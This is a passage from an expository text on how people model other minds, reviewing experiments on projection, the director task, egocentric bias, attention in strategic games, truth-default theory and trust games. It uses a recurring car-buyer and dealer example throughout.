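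Leaf Van Boven and colleagues divide this kind of projection into two judgments. A person first estimates how she would react in the other's situation, and then adjusts for how the other differs from her. Even if she gets the second judgment right, an error in the first can make her prediction wrong. For example, a buyer may know that the seller is more patient than she is but misjudge how owning the car would change the price she herself would ask.

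### Similar people and strangers

If projection works best within one's own population, people should project onto those who resemble them and use other information about everyone else. Daniel Ames found roughly this pattern. Farrar and Ostojić report that his participants projected less and stereotyped more when judging the attitudes and desires of someone who seemed unlike them.

This policy is reasonable if people who seem similar are similar in the relevant way. But an observer often has only an accent or a shared hobby to go on. If a seller mentions that he grew up in the buyer's town, she has a reason to guess what he would disclose from what she would disclose herself, though their shared hometown may have no bearing on what he discloses.

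Farrar and Ostojić tested whether dissimilarity also protects people against the curse of knowledge. White adults from Britain and the United States read about a ball that someone had moved between four containers. The character looking for it was white, West African or a dog. The table shows how many percentage points knowing the ball's true location added to the probability participants gave that location.

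| Experiment | Participants | White character | West African character | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 281 | 15 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 744 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

Participants in the first experiment might have thought the dog could smell the ball, so Farrar and Ostojić put the searcher behind a window in the second. The bias then disappeared for both the dog and the West African character, which suggested that only characters similar to the participants triggered it. The third experiment repeated the second with more than twice as many people, and the bias appeared for all three characters.

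Todd and co-workers had earlier found that German participants showed the bias when judging a German character but not a Turkish one. When Farrar and Ostojić pooled those data with their own results for human characters, they did find a significant effect of group. They suggest that the division between Germans and Turks may be more prominent for German participants. This division apparently extends to machines, since German students attributed fewer human traits to a robot labelled Turkish.

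Ames's finding is compatible with the dog result. A woman who decides that a stranger is unlike her has a reason to stop using her own tastes as evidence about his. But she can't set aside her knowledge of where the ball is just because a dog is looking for it.

### Stereotypes and models put together on the spot

A stereotype is a belief about a person's traits based on their group. It can be a good Bayesian prior if the group has those traits at the assumed rate and the person is a typical draw from it. It should then lose influence as evidence about the individual comes in.

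Roth (2024), in *Robust, Efficient, Dynamic Theory of Mind*, studied how much people rely on such general knowledge. She asked 40 people in Britain for examples of the beliefs, goals, intentions, habits, preferences and opinions of six targets: their mother, their best friend, a bus driver, children in general, the police and the ruling party. They also explained why they thought each example was true. They based 62% of the 865 attributions on general knowledge about a category and 30% on the target's actions. They cited actions more often for targets they knew personally.

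Some answers were oddly specific, even though the bus driver was fictional. One participant said that bus drivers prefer to work during the day because evening buses have difficult passengers. Another thought that a bus driver would rather be at home because he misses his family. Roth proposes that people put together an ad hoc representation of a person when they need one, using whatever general knowledge fits, rather than keeping a complete model of each person in memory. This saves storage and lets them deal with strangers, but an invented detail can feel as informative as an observed one.

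Only 1% of the explanations referred to the participant's own experience or views, which seems hard to reconcile with anchoring on oneself. The choice of targets may explain part of this, since most people don't feel similar to the police or the ruling party, and Ames's result suggests they would stereotype such groups. People may also project without noticing and then present the result as general knowledge about children or bus drivers, so their stated reasons can't settle how they reached their answers.

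*Cutting Corners in Theory of Mind* (Roth, Marsella and Barsalou, 2022) reports an experiment in which people's own knowledge affected the reasons they gave for their predictions more clearly than the predictions themselves. Sixty people watched a figure search a maze for a book and predicted which way it would turn. The figure didn't know where the book was. Some participants saw the book throughout, some saw it briefly at the start and some never saw it. Those who had seen it gave significantly more explanations from their own point of view, such as that the figure would go where the book was. Their predictions also leaned towards the book, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

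Roth also studied what happens to stereotypes when people meet a member of the group. She interviewed 11 visitors before and after a session of the Human Library, an organisation that arranges conversations with people from stigmatised groups. Beforehand, the visitors drew detailed conclusions from little more than a label. One expected a disabled child to be somewhat spoiled, because she would be the centre of her parents' attention. After the conversation, the same visitor described a girl who had translated for her parents at medical appointments and left out whatever she thought would upset them. The visitors generally came away with more detailed and more favourable views. But they had all chosen to attend and were already fairly open-minded, so the study can't show whether less willing people would change at all. It also can't show how long the change lasts, because Roth didn't follow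 the visitors up later.

Using a person's group as a prior is also risky when people can choose which group they appear to belong to. Suppose 70% of private sellers disclose faults, and a buyer therefore prefers advertisements that appear to be from private sellers. If a quarter of those advertisements come from traders posing as private owners, and only 20% of these traders disclose faults, the chance that a seller tells her about a fault falls to about 58%. Her stereotype of private owners is still accurate, but she has misjudged which sellers are private owners.

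### Taking behaviour for character

Observers also infer too much from what a person does. Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed this in *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967). Their participants read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him).

When participants believed that the writer had chosen the position, they rated the pro-Castro author at 59.6 and the anti-Castro author at 17.4. This is sensible, since people usually defend what they believe. When participants were told that someone else had assigned the position, the ratings were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap between the two authors shrank from about 42 points to 21 but did not disappear. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to take behaviour as a reflection of a person's character or opinions even when the situation is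 enough to explain it.

If every writer does as instructed, a supporter and an opponent of Castro are equally likely to produce the assigned essay. By Bayes' rule, the essay is then no evidence of the writer's own view, and participants should give both writers the same rating. But a writer who disagrees with the assigned position might refuse or write a feeble essay, so a persuasive one may be some evidence of sincerity. That could justify a small gap between the ratings, though 21 points seems a lot.

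Projection could have helped here. A reader who imagined a teacher assigning her the pro-Castro side would see that she too would write a pro-Castro essay. People often don't seem to ask themselves this. Only 2% of the explanations Roth collected mentioned external circumstances, although her questions about beliefs and habits invited answers about the person. The situation explains a great deal in a showroom, where a salesman on commission has a reason to be friendly to everyone who comes in. His friendliness is therefore weak evidence that he likes a particular buyer or means to treat her well.

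### What feedback and practice change

Telling people to consider what the other person knows doesn't help much. In an earlier experiment that Damen and colleagues describe, readers of the voicemail stories first had to say what the friend knew, and the experimenters corrected any wrong answers. The readers still expected the friend to notice the sarcasm.

Damen and colleagues then tried two kinds of feedback with 142 students, who judged each of 12 voicemails twice. After the first judgment, some students learned how accurate they had been. Others read a continuation of the story that revealed how the friend took the message, for instance that she went home to look for her dancing shoes. A control group read an irrelevant continuation. Students answered on the scale from 1 (sincere) to 7 (sarcastic), and the correct answer for the sarcastic messages was 1. Their second judgments of these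 messages averaged 3.8 in the control group, 1.8 after accuracy feedback and 1.6 after the story continuation.

The experimenters measured bias separately from accuracy by comparing these stories with others in which the speaker really had enjoyed himself. An unbiased reader should give the same answer for both, since the friend knows equally little. The control group rated the sarcastic messages 0.64 points higher, and the accuracy group still rated them 0.42 points higher. The difference disappeared only in the group that had read the continuation, which had practically told them the answer. The benefit didn't carry over to their first judgments of each story, which averaged 3.9, not reliably better than the control group's 4.3.

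Accuracy feedback did carry over, and first judgments in that group averaged 2.7. However, the students may not have learned to take another's perspective. The right answer was always "sincere", so anyone who noticed could improve just by choosing low numbers. Ratings of the sincere messages also fell, as one would expect from this strategy.

The wording of the task can matter too. Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, had people judge what colour an object would look through a blue filter. When participants couldn't see the filtered colour and worked it out from a rule, their answers leaned towards the object's true colour. The bias disappeared when the experimenters asked them to imagine what another person saw. This is encouraging, but learning how a dealer sees a car is harder than learning what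 a colour filter does, because the filter changes what everyone sees in the same way and participants could look through it beforehand.

*How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest result for practice. Participants looked at a grid of digits on a screen with an avatar at the left or right edge. To find the right digit, they had to work out how the digits looked to the avatar, since a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side. They then pressed a button for the digit's position in the grid, either from their own view or from the avatar's.

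In the second experiment, with 36 people, those who began with their own position answered 482 milliseconds faster from it than from the avatar's. Those who began with the avatar's position later showed no advantage for their own. When the target and distractor were the same shape turned upside down, they were 253 milliseconds faster from the avatar's position, a reversal of the usual bias. In a third experiment, which mixed the two kinds of response, people were also more accurate from the avatar's position, with a median of 90% compared with 72% from their own. The task was hard, and the experimenters excluded 43 participants for low accuracy.

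The effect of practice lasted through a block of 8 to 10 minutes. In earlier work with the director task, where people follow instructions from someone who can't see every object, it had lasted for a single trial. Practice at pressing the avatar's buttons did not produce the effect by itself. When Samuel and colleagues replaced the digits with a square and a cross, which look the same from every side, people were still 820 milliseconds faster from their own position, whichever position they took first.

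A smaller bias doesn't necessarily mean that people understand the other side better. In the first experiment, people who had practised the avatar's position were 515 milliseconds slower from their own position than people who started with their own. The order didn't reliably affect how fast people were from the avatar's position. The gap closed only because their own view had become harder to use.

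Samuel and colleagues call their task artificial and leave open whether such practice would affect judgments of beliefs, preferences or emotions. No participant had to estimate what a better-informed person knew, so the experiments can't show that a buyer could train herself to read a dealer. The dealer is in a better position to learn. If he sells forty cars a month, he learns forty times what a customer would agree to, while she may buy one car in five years and never learn what he would have accepted.

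## What people attend to, and when they think about minds at all

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked participants what another person believed or wanted. In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves that another mind matters. In 2017 Prue Leith, a judge on *The Great British Bake Off*, congratulated the winner on Twitter hours before British viewers saw the final, because she was abroad and forgot the time difference. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (Wang, Ciranova and colleagues, 2020) uses her mistake to distinguish having theory of mind from using it. Leith surely understood time zones, and she knew that the viewers hadn't seen the result, but she didn't apply this knowledge when she tweeted.

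Researchers have studied people's ability to understand minds far more than their use of it. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) complain in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* that experimenters usually create the most favourable conditions for people to show this ability, and so learn little about how well people perform.

### The director task

The best-known test of how people use theory of mind in everyday life is a game with a shelf. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), 20 participants sat one at a time in front of an upright shelf with sixteen slots. A "director" on the other side told them which objects to move. Participants thought he was another volunteer, but he was following a script. Covers on his side hid the contents of a few slots from him, and participants could see which slots these were.

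One shelf held three candles, with the smallest in a covered slot that hid it from the director. When he asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see. On another shelf, the lowest block was hidden from him, so by "the bottom block" he had to mean the one above it. Each participant worked through six shelves like these and six comparison shelves, on which the covered slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey in place of the smallest candle.

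A camera on a headband recorded where participants looked. On average, they looked at the hidden candle about 0.6 seconds before the right one, and they settled on the right object about 1.4 seconds later than they did with the comparison shelves. In 23% of the critical trials, they reached for the hidden object. They corrected themselves in about a quarter of these cases and moved the wrong object in the rest. With the comparison shelves, nobody reached for the covered slot.

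A second experiment addressed the possibility that some participants had lost track of what the director could see. This time, 40 people hid the objects in the covered slots themselves, but they still reached for them in 20% of trials. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, they looked mostly at objects that both players could see. They seem to have been preparing to take the director's view into account, but when he spoke, they searched the whole shelf.

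In 2003, Keysar, Lin and Barr made the director's ignorance even harder to overlook by having participants put an object in an opaque bag. In one experiment, participants also believed that the director was wrong about what the object was. About seven in ten participants in the first experiment still tried to move the bag at least once when the director's instructions matched the hidden object. According to Wang and colleagues, people were about as egocentric when the director had a false belief as when he simply didn't know.

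Keysar and colleagues suggest that listeners satisfice, settling for an interpretation that is usually good enough. Interpreting words from one's own point of view takes little effort, speakers usually choose words to suit the listener, and a speaker who sees the listener reach for the wrong candle can correct her. If, for example, one request in twenty fits something only the listener can see, and she gets a fifth of those wrong, she misunderstands 1% of all requests, a small loss compared with the effort saved on the other 99%.

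The size of the error in the laboratory depends partly on the speaker's script. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares scripted directors with unscripted ones and concludes that the scripted requests were uncooperative, because they gave less information than a listener could reasonably expect. A real speaker who knows that some slots are hidden from him has a reason to be more specific and ask for, say, "the small red candle". A listener who relies on this is using theory of mind, but she will make mistakes when a speaker is less specific.

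Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the director task reliably tests theory-of-mind use. A participant could pass it by ignoring every covered slot, without considering what the director knows. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger argue that the task's artificial demands limit people's perspective-taking. When other experimenters replaced the director with a camera, participants did no better or worse. This suggests they were treating the task as a problem about covered slots, though people may also think of a camera as having a point of view.

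These objections make it hard to read the 23% as a general failure rate, but they don't explain why people who had hidden an object themselves reached for it when someone who couldn't see it asked for something else. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) also note that tests suited to normal adults generally reveal perspective-taking errors, so the director task isn't the only evidence of these errors.

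### What one worked example changed

Wang and colleagues gave 68 young adults a computer version of the director task. The experimenter pointed to the covered slots and told everyone that the director didn't know about the objects there, so she couldn't ask for them. The experimenter then reminded half the participants to consider the director's perspective, and instead gave the other half a worked example. If the director asks for "the short torch", the experimenter explained, you might be tempted to move one torch, but she can't see it, so she must mean another.

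Participants who got only the reminder chose the hidden object in 56% of critical trials, compared with 5% for those who heard the example. The example group also got their first right answer sooner, after an average of 1.4 trials rather than 4.6.

The example had two parts, a warning against the tempting object and an explanation of which object the director must mean. Wang and colleagues gave the parts separately in a second experiment with 100 people. The table shows how often each group chose the hidden object.

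| Part of the example given | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Both parts | 9% |
| Only which object the director must mean | 13% |
| Only the warning against the tempting object | 21% |
| Neither | 38% |

Explaining what the director must mean had a statistically significant effect. The warning did not, although average performance was better with it. This fits Ian Apperly's division of mentalizing into three stages: working out what is in someone's mind, storing it, and using it to interpret what they do. The participants knew what the director could see, and they didn't have to remember it because the display was in front of them. Most of their errors therefore seem to come from the last stage, where they had to work out what her words meant given her limited view.

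A poor score on the task is weak evidence that someone lacks the ability, since thirty seconds of instruction can remove nearly all the errors. It is better evidence of what they will do without prompting. The example may also have taught people a rule that gave the right answers without considering the director's perspective. In earlier work by Apperly and his colleagues, participants did much better when told to ignore slots with a grey background than when told to consider the director's perspective, although both instructions led to the same answers. After their first right answer, people still chose the hidden object in 9% of later trials in the first experiment and 15% in the second, whereas they should have stopped making errors if the example had simply cleared up a misunderstanding.

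### A fast system and a flexible one

People follow each other's glances in conversation without apparent effort, yet participants in the director task struggled to use one simple fact about what someone could see. Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have at least two systems for tracking what others see and believe. One is fast, needs little memory or attention, and is shared by infants and adults. The other is slower, develops later, and can represent any belief that a person can put into words.

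The fast system is efficient because its model of the mind is simple. It records where a person encountered an object and predicts that she will act as though the object were still there. This is enough to predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, but the system doesn't represent how a person thinks of an object. Suppose a dealer knows that the car traded in on Monday has a bad gearbox, but doesn't realise that the blue hatchback in front of him is that car. To predict that he will praise the hatchback sincerely, an observer has to represent one car under two descriptions, which only the flexible system can do.

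Apperly and Butterfill call such restrictions signature limits, and these limits make the proposal testable. If infants and hurried adults use the same fast system, both should fail on problems about identity even when they succeed on problems about location. Edwards and Low (2019) also cite findings that adults reason less well about beliefs while doing a second task, which supports the other half of the account, that this reasoning uses a system with limited capacity.

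### Does another person's view intrude?

*Seeing It Their Way* (2010), by Dana Samson and her colleagues, provided the best-known evidence for a fast system in adults. Participants saw a picture of a room with red discs on its walls and a figure standing in the middle, facing left or right. They had to say, as fast as they could, whether a given number matched how many discs they saw or, on other trials, how many the figure saw. If one disc was in front of the figure and one behind it, the participant saw two and the figure saw one.

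People were slower and less accurate about their own view when the figure saw a different number. This happened even when nobody ever asked them about the figure's view. Samson and her colleagues concluded that people quickly and unintentionally calculate what others see. If so, another person's view can interfere with one's own, the reverse of the egocentric errors in the director task.

Cecilia Heyes offered a simpler explanation. A figure facing left draws viewers' attention to the left, so they quickly notice the discs there and take longer to count the rest, without needing to represent what anybody sees. Heyes calls such processes submentalizing, because they produce the same behaviour as mentalizing by more general means. When she and her co-workers replaced the figure with an arrow in 2014, people showed the same interference.

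The arrow result shows that a direction cue alone can cause the effect, but when the cue is a person, people might still think about what that person sees. A better test keeps the figure facing the same way but blocks its view of the discs. If the interference comes from people calculating what the figure sees, it should disappear.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the interference depends on the figure being able to see the discs. Furlanetto and co-workers (2016) gave the figure goggles that participants had learned were either transparent or opaque, and found interference only with the transparent pair. Cole and co-workers (2016) placed barriers in front of the figure and found that the interference remained. Conway and co-workers (2017) repeated the goggles test in two larger experiments, and in another told participants that a cloaking device made the discs invisible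 to the figure. In all three, the interference didn't depend on whether the figure could see the discs.

On balance, these tests favour Heyes's explanation of this task. The larger experiments found no sign that people took account of what the figure could see, and an attention cue explains the slower answers without assuming that they did. Later experiments also undercut a similar claim about belief. Kovács and co-workers reported in 2010 that adults detected a ball faster when a cartoon bystander believed it was there, even though the bystander was irrelevant to their task. Other researchers reproduced the pattern and traced it to the timing of a button press that checked whether participants were paying attention.

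These failures do not refute the two-systems account, which also relies on evidence from infants. But they remove some of its best evidence that adults keep track of other people's views when they have no reason to. The finding that people look where others look is still well supported, so a seller can draw a buyer's attention to new paintwork by looking at it, even if the buyer doesn't think about what the seller is thinking.

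### Ready in advance or on demand

In *Theory of mind on demand*, Roth and Marsella (2026) extend Roth's idea that people put together a model of someone when they need one. They propose that people first weigh the likely benefit of understanding someone against the effort, and so may form no model at all. For example, a passenger may have no opinion about what the bus driver wants until he stops the bus between stops.

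The evidence for this comes from Roth's survey about mothers, bus drivers, the police and others. The answers were short, averaging about five words for what someone thinks or wants and eight for the explanation. Many seemed to come from a general template of a person who seeks what they like and avoids effort. One participant thought that the police prefer easy targets because quick wins make them look effective. Another had once planned to steal candy from the fridge and so attributed the same plan to children in general.

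Such answers would look much the same if people had formed their views of bus drivers years earlier. Roth and Marsella acknowledge this, and they didn't measure response times. The survey also can't show how often people think about minds without a prompt, because every item prompted them to. Roth and Marsella present reactive theory of mind as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

An older experiment comes closer to a test. As Cohen and German (2009) describe it, Apperly and his co-workers asked adults to track an object's location in a false-belief scene, but not anyone's belief about it. The adults answered unexpected questions about the belief more slowly than questions about the object. They may have been working out the belief on the spot, though they could also have noted it earlier and been slow to retrieve it.

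People can save a great deal of effort by mentalizing only when they need to, if they recognise when that is. A car buyer is likely to think about the dealer's motives if he refuses to open the bonnet, but she may never think about them if he is pleasant and nothing surprises her.

### What players look at in games

Economists can observe part of this failure directly in games with known payoffs, because the other side's payoffs show its motives. A player who never looks at those payoffs can't be using them to predict what the other side will do.

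In the game below, one player chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 9, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Bottom | 3, 2 | 5, 6 |

The first player's own payoffs average 5.5 for Top and 4 for Bottom, so Top looks better to someone who considers only those. But the second player does better with Right whatever the first player does, since 8 beats 5 and 6 beats 2. A first player who checks the second player's payoffs should therefore expect Right and choose Bottom, which pays 5 instead of 2.

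Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta recorded such checks in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (2001). Participants played 18 games on a computer that hid each payoff in a box. They could open the boxes with the mouse in any order and as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and the computer recorded every opening. They saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from earlier games how others played.

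Each way of reasoning leaves traces in this record. Someone who treats the other player's choices as equally likely needs only her own payoffs. Someone who expects the other player to reason in that way must open the other player's boxes too, and compare the payoffs of his options with each other. These are the first two steps of level-k reasoning, in which each level best-responds to the one below, and they described most of the participants well. Those whose searches departed from what an equilibrium calculation requires also tended to depart from equilibrium in their choices. (In equilibrium, each player's choice is a best response to the other's.)

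Most of them could probably have learned to do better. Costa-Gomes and his co-workers trained a separate group to find the equilibrium and paid them for identifying it, and this group usually succeeded. As with the worked example in the director task, people could follow the reasoning once someone had shown them how to use the information.

Hiding payoffs in boxes makes people look more slowly and deliberately than they normally do. In *Strategic Sophistication and Attention in Games* (2015), Luca Polonio, Sibilla Di Guida and Giorgio Coricelli left all the payoffs visible and tracked players' eyes instead. They grouped people by how their eyes moved in one class of games and predicted what each group would choose in others. Some players looked almost entirely at their own payoffs, some mainly compared the two payoffs inside each cell, and others examined both players' options more fully.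 People's looking habits stayed much the same across classes of games.

Eye movements can distinguish different reasons for the same choice. In the game above, a player might choose Top because she hasn't noticed that the other player prefers Right, or because Top and Left together give the highest total, 14, and she hopes that he will cooperate. The first kind of player hardly looks at his payoffs, while the second keeps comparing them with her own. Polonio and his co-workers could use this difference to tell whether a choice came from limited reasoning or from concern for the other player.

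A substantial group of players ignored the other side's payoffs. The size of the group varies with the game and with how few glances count as ignoring. Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and their co-workers published a more direct count in 2002, from a bargaining game with hidden boxes. Two players took turns making offers, for up to three rounds, to divide a sum that fell from $5 to $2.50 and then to $1.25. To work out what the other side should accept now, a player has to know what the other side could get later. In roughly a tenth to a fifth of trials, players left one of the boxes with the later sums unopened.

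If both players were selfish and reasoned back from the last round, the first offer would be about $1.25. In the last round, the player making the offer could keep nearly all of the $1.25 available. The player making the second offer must therefore give up about $1.25 of the $2.50 available in that round, and can keep only the other $1.25. Actual first offers averaged a little over $2. Fairness explains part of the difference, but players who looked ahead more made offers closer to $1.25, and so did players whom the experimenters taught to reason backwards.

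A player who never opened a box can't have used the number inside, unless she guessed it. Looking is weaker evidence, because a player may look at a number without understanding it, or look longer at an option because she already intends to choose it.

### What a party who controls the display can gain

In the game above, the second player gets 8 when the first player overlooks his payoffs and chooses Top, but only 6 when she reads them and chooses Bottom. Suppose 30% of first players overlook his payoffs when these appear next to their own, and 60% do when he moves them to a second page. Moving them raises his average payoff from 6.6 to 7.2 and lowers the first players' average from 4.1 to 3.2, even though he hasn't lied and they can still find his payoffs.

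Moving the numbers might not double the share of players who ignore them. Costa-Gomes and his co-workers also had a group play with every payoff visible, and these players made much the same choices as those who had to open boxes. Needing one click to see a payoff evidently changed few choices. The second player may gain more from people who would have ignored his payoffs anyway, if he can identify them. A few earlier games would help him do that if their habits are as stable as Polonio and his co-workers found.

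A dealer controls a display of this kind when he prepares a loan offer. Suppose the buyer can pay $210 a month for 48 months or $180 a month for 60 months, and the dealer's commission is $100 on the shorter loan and $400 on the longer one. If the sheet shows only the monthly payments, the longer loan looks cheaper, though it costs $10,800 in total and the shorter one costs $10,080. The sheet also leaves out the commissions, so nothing on it prompts the buyer to wonder why the dealer recommends the longer loan.

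The experiments with the director suggest how someone on her side can redesign the sheet. A line stating that the dealer earns commission resembles the reminder after which people still chose the wrong object in 56% of trials, because it gives her a fact about him and leaves her to work out what follows. A worked example would show that he earns $300 more if she takes the longer loan, so he has a reason to recommend it even if the shorter one suits her better. The experiments did not involve car buying, however, and a buyer who knows the dealer's motive must still decide which loan she can afford.

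## Taking statements and silences at face value

A buyer who reads a dealer's loan sheet will probably believe its figures and may never wonder what the dealer left off. Believing the figures is an example of the truth default, the tendency to believe what one is told unless something prompts suspicion. Overlooking the omission is a related shortcut, in which a person treats silence as uninformative.

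### Belief as the starting point

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built a theory on this default and first set it out at article length in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014). The idea goes back to an experiment from graduate school, in which he and Steve McCornack made people suspicious of a speaker and found that they still tended to believe the speaker. Levine recalls on his web page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first blamed lazy thinking. He now considers the default useful, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work if listeners questioned everything.

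Listeners look for lies only when something brings lying to mind, such as an obvious motive, a contradiction with known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without such a trigger, people catch almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant, whom real participants almost never suspect. The director in Keysar's shelf game was an impostor of this kind. But experimenters prepare such deceptions carefully, and participants have little to lose by believing them, so the example doesn't show how well people detect lies that could cost them money.

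### What the 54% measures

Most experiments on lie detection prompt participants to think about lying by asking them about it. Participants typically see or hear strangers make statements, half of which are lies, and judge whether each one is true. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people, who judged without training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe statements even when asked to judge them.

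Watching a speaker's face and hands helps less than listening to him. People were worse at telling lies from truths with silent video than with sound or even a written transcript. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive, so a nervous but honest seller may be disbelieved. There is little evidence that a few people are especially good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which the best individual score was about 75%, no higher than luck could produce among so many people. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

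Levine's explanation is that some people seem honest and others don't, whatever they are saying. Nearly everyone believes a smooth liar and doubts an awkward person who is telling the truth. Over many speakers, these errors almost cancel out the correct judgments. Suspicious listeners are no more accurate overall, because they catch more lies but also reject more truths. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a similar result for trusting people, who believe more of what they hear but are no more or less accurate.

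Outside the laboratory, people can compare a statement with other evidence, ask further questions and think about motives. Levine argues that they detect lies much better this way than the experiments suggest. A buyer would therefore learn more from the car's service record than from the dealer's eye contact.

### How much depends on the share of lies

Suppose a listener believes 80% of true statements and spots 40% of lies. If 95% of the statements she hears are true, she is right

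0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.78,

or 78% of the time. If only half are true, she is right 60% of the time, although her ability is the same. Laboratory tests that use equal numbers of truths and lies therefore make a believing listener look worse than she would in a mostly honest world.

She would do even better in that world by believing everything, since she would then be right 95% of the time. Judging each statement gives her more correct answers than believing everything only when fewer than two-thirds of the statements are true. When 95% are true and she judges each one, she disbelieves 21 statements in every hundred, and 19 of those are true.

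One kind of error is often worse than the other, but counting correct answers treats them as equally bad. Suppose that believing a lie about a car costs her $2,000, and that she pays $100 for an inspection whenever she doubts a statement. If 95% of statements are true, believing everything costs her an average of $100 per statement. Using her poor judgment costs her an average of $81, with $60 from lies she believes and $21 from inspections. Even a weak ability to spot lies can be worth using when believing a lie costs much more than checking.

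The 95% is also an average over everything people tell her. A dealer can tell the truth about the colour, the mileage and the number of previous owners, all of which she can check, and lie only about the gearbox. He will then have an excellent record with her when he tells the lie that matters.

### Are listeners always on guard?

On a rival account, people don't start by simply believing what they are told. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, propose that humans have mental mechanisms for evaluating what they hear, because depending on others for information exposes them to error and deceit. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews experiments in which people compare messages with what they already believe and give more weight to sources who seem competent and well-meaning. He argues that a reasonably well-adapted species shouldn't be strongly gullible,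 since gullible listeners would keep accepting messages that harm them.

In both accounts, people believe most of what they hear and become doubtful when a claim is strange or the speaker has something to gain. The rest of the time, an ordinary listener doesn't evaluate the statement at all in Levine's account, whereas in the vigilance account she evaluates it with little effort and without noticing, and usually accepts it.

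Many findings fit either view. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, most readers who knew nothing about the background believed three statements about sexual harassment. Learning of a possible motive to lie made readers more doubtful, unless the statement was of high quality. This could be because a motive triggers suspicion or because people always weigh the source against the content. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, likewise find that truth-default theory and another rival, which holds that people use Bayesian reasoning to judge honesty, make many of the same predictions about behavior.

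Even asking people what they thought may not show whether they took a statement at face value. In *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, most voters who had watched a campaign interview didn't mention deception when they listed their thoughts, including voters who had watched a candidate from the other party. But they reported distrust and suspicion on rating scales. The scales may have prompted the suspicion, or the voters may have had doubts that they hadn't thought worth listing.

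A better test would measure belief without mentioning honesty. People could bet on a seller's claims while an experimenter makes the claims less plausible in small steps. If people believe until something triggers suspicion, each person's bets should stay level and then drop. If they are always weighing plausibility, the bets should shrink a little at every step. The experimenter would have to define a trigger beforehand, or someone who thinks people believe by default could count every small step as a trigger.

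Another test is to interrupt people just after they have understood a statement. Daniel Gilbert, whose work Levine draws on, did this in 1990 with invented meanings for foreign words, each then labeled true or false. Interruptions made people more likely to misremember false statements as true, but not true ones as false, as if they believed each statement first and needed extra effort to reject it. In 2009, Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people with relevant background knowledge could reject false statements despite such interference. Together, these results suggest that listeners tend to believe a statement unless they know enough to check it quickly.

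A buyer who knows nothing about gearboxes can't check what a dealer tells her about one. She can still consider whether he is competent and well-meaning, but he obviously knows the car, and he can pretend to mean well.

### Trusting a stranger with money

Buyers lose nothing by believing a seller until they act on that belief, usually by handing over money. Economists study that step with the trust game. *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which two strangers each have 100 dirhams. The first player, the trustor, can keep her money or send it all to the second player, the trustee. The experimenter quadruples whatever she sends, so the trustee then has 500. He can split this evenly, leaving each of them with 250, or keep it all.

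Sending the money pays on average if the chance of an even split is above 40%, since 0.4 × 250 = 100. The trustor has no good way to estimate that chance when the trustee is a stranger she will never meet again. Krueger and colleagues therefore discuss ten heuristics she might use, including copying what others do, trusting members of her own group, and asking whether she would return the money herself.

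Some of these rules ignore information that would protect her. Trustors focus on their own possible payoffs and give little attention to the trustee's, much like the players who left the other side's boxes unopened. In this game, the trustee gains 250 dirhams by betraying her, and the size of that gain is a good clue to what he will do. Ignoring it is harmless when his interests include hers, as a parent's usually include a child's, but it can lose her money when the two are strangers.

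People also tend to leave money where it is when they are tired. In an experiment by Anthony Evans and co-workers, when the money started with the trustors, those mentally worn out by another task sent less than rested ones. When it started with the trustee and trustors had to take back whatever they didn't want to invest, the tired ones trusted more. The starting position made no difference to rested, attentive people. A dealer who already holds a tired buyer's deposit may benefit from the same inertia.

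One argument for trusting people is that it shows how trustworthy they are. A woman who thinks only 30% of strangers would return her money keeps it, so she never discovers that the true figure is 60%. If she had overestimated the figure instead, she would find out by losing money. Krueger and colleagues conclude that people who trust come to have more accurate expectations than people who rarely do. Experience is a less reliable guide if the trustee can adapt. A swindler may return several small sums to convince her that he is reliable, then keep the first large one.

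### Is cooperation a reflex?

David Rand and his colleagues proposed a stronger version of the default to trust, called the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life, cooperating usually benefits people because they meet again and care about their reputations. They may therefore develop a habit of cooperating and bring it into one-off games with strangers, where selfishness earns more. If so, someone who must decide quickly should be more generous than someone with time to notice that the game is different.

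Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported such an effect in 2012. Participants in groups of four chose how much money to put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally, so a player got back only 50 cents for each dollar she contributed. Those who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds.

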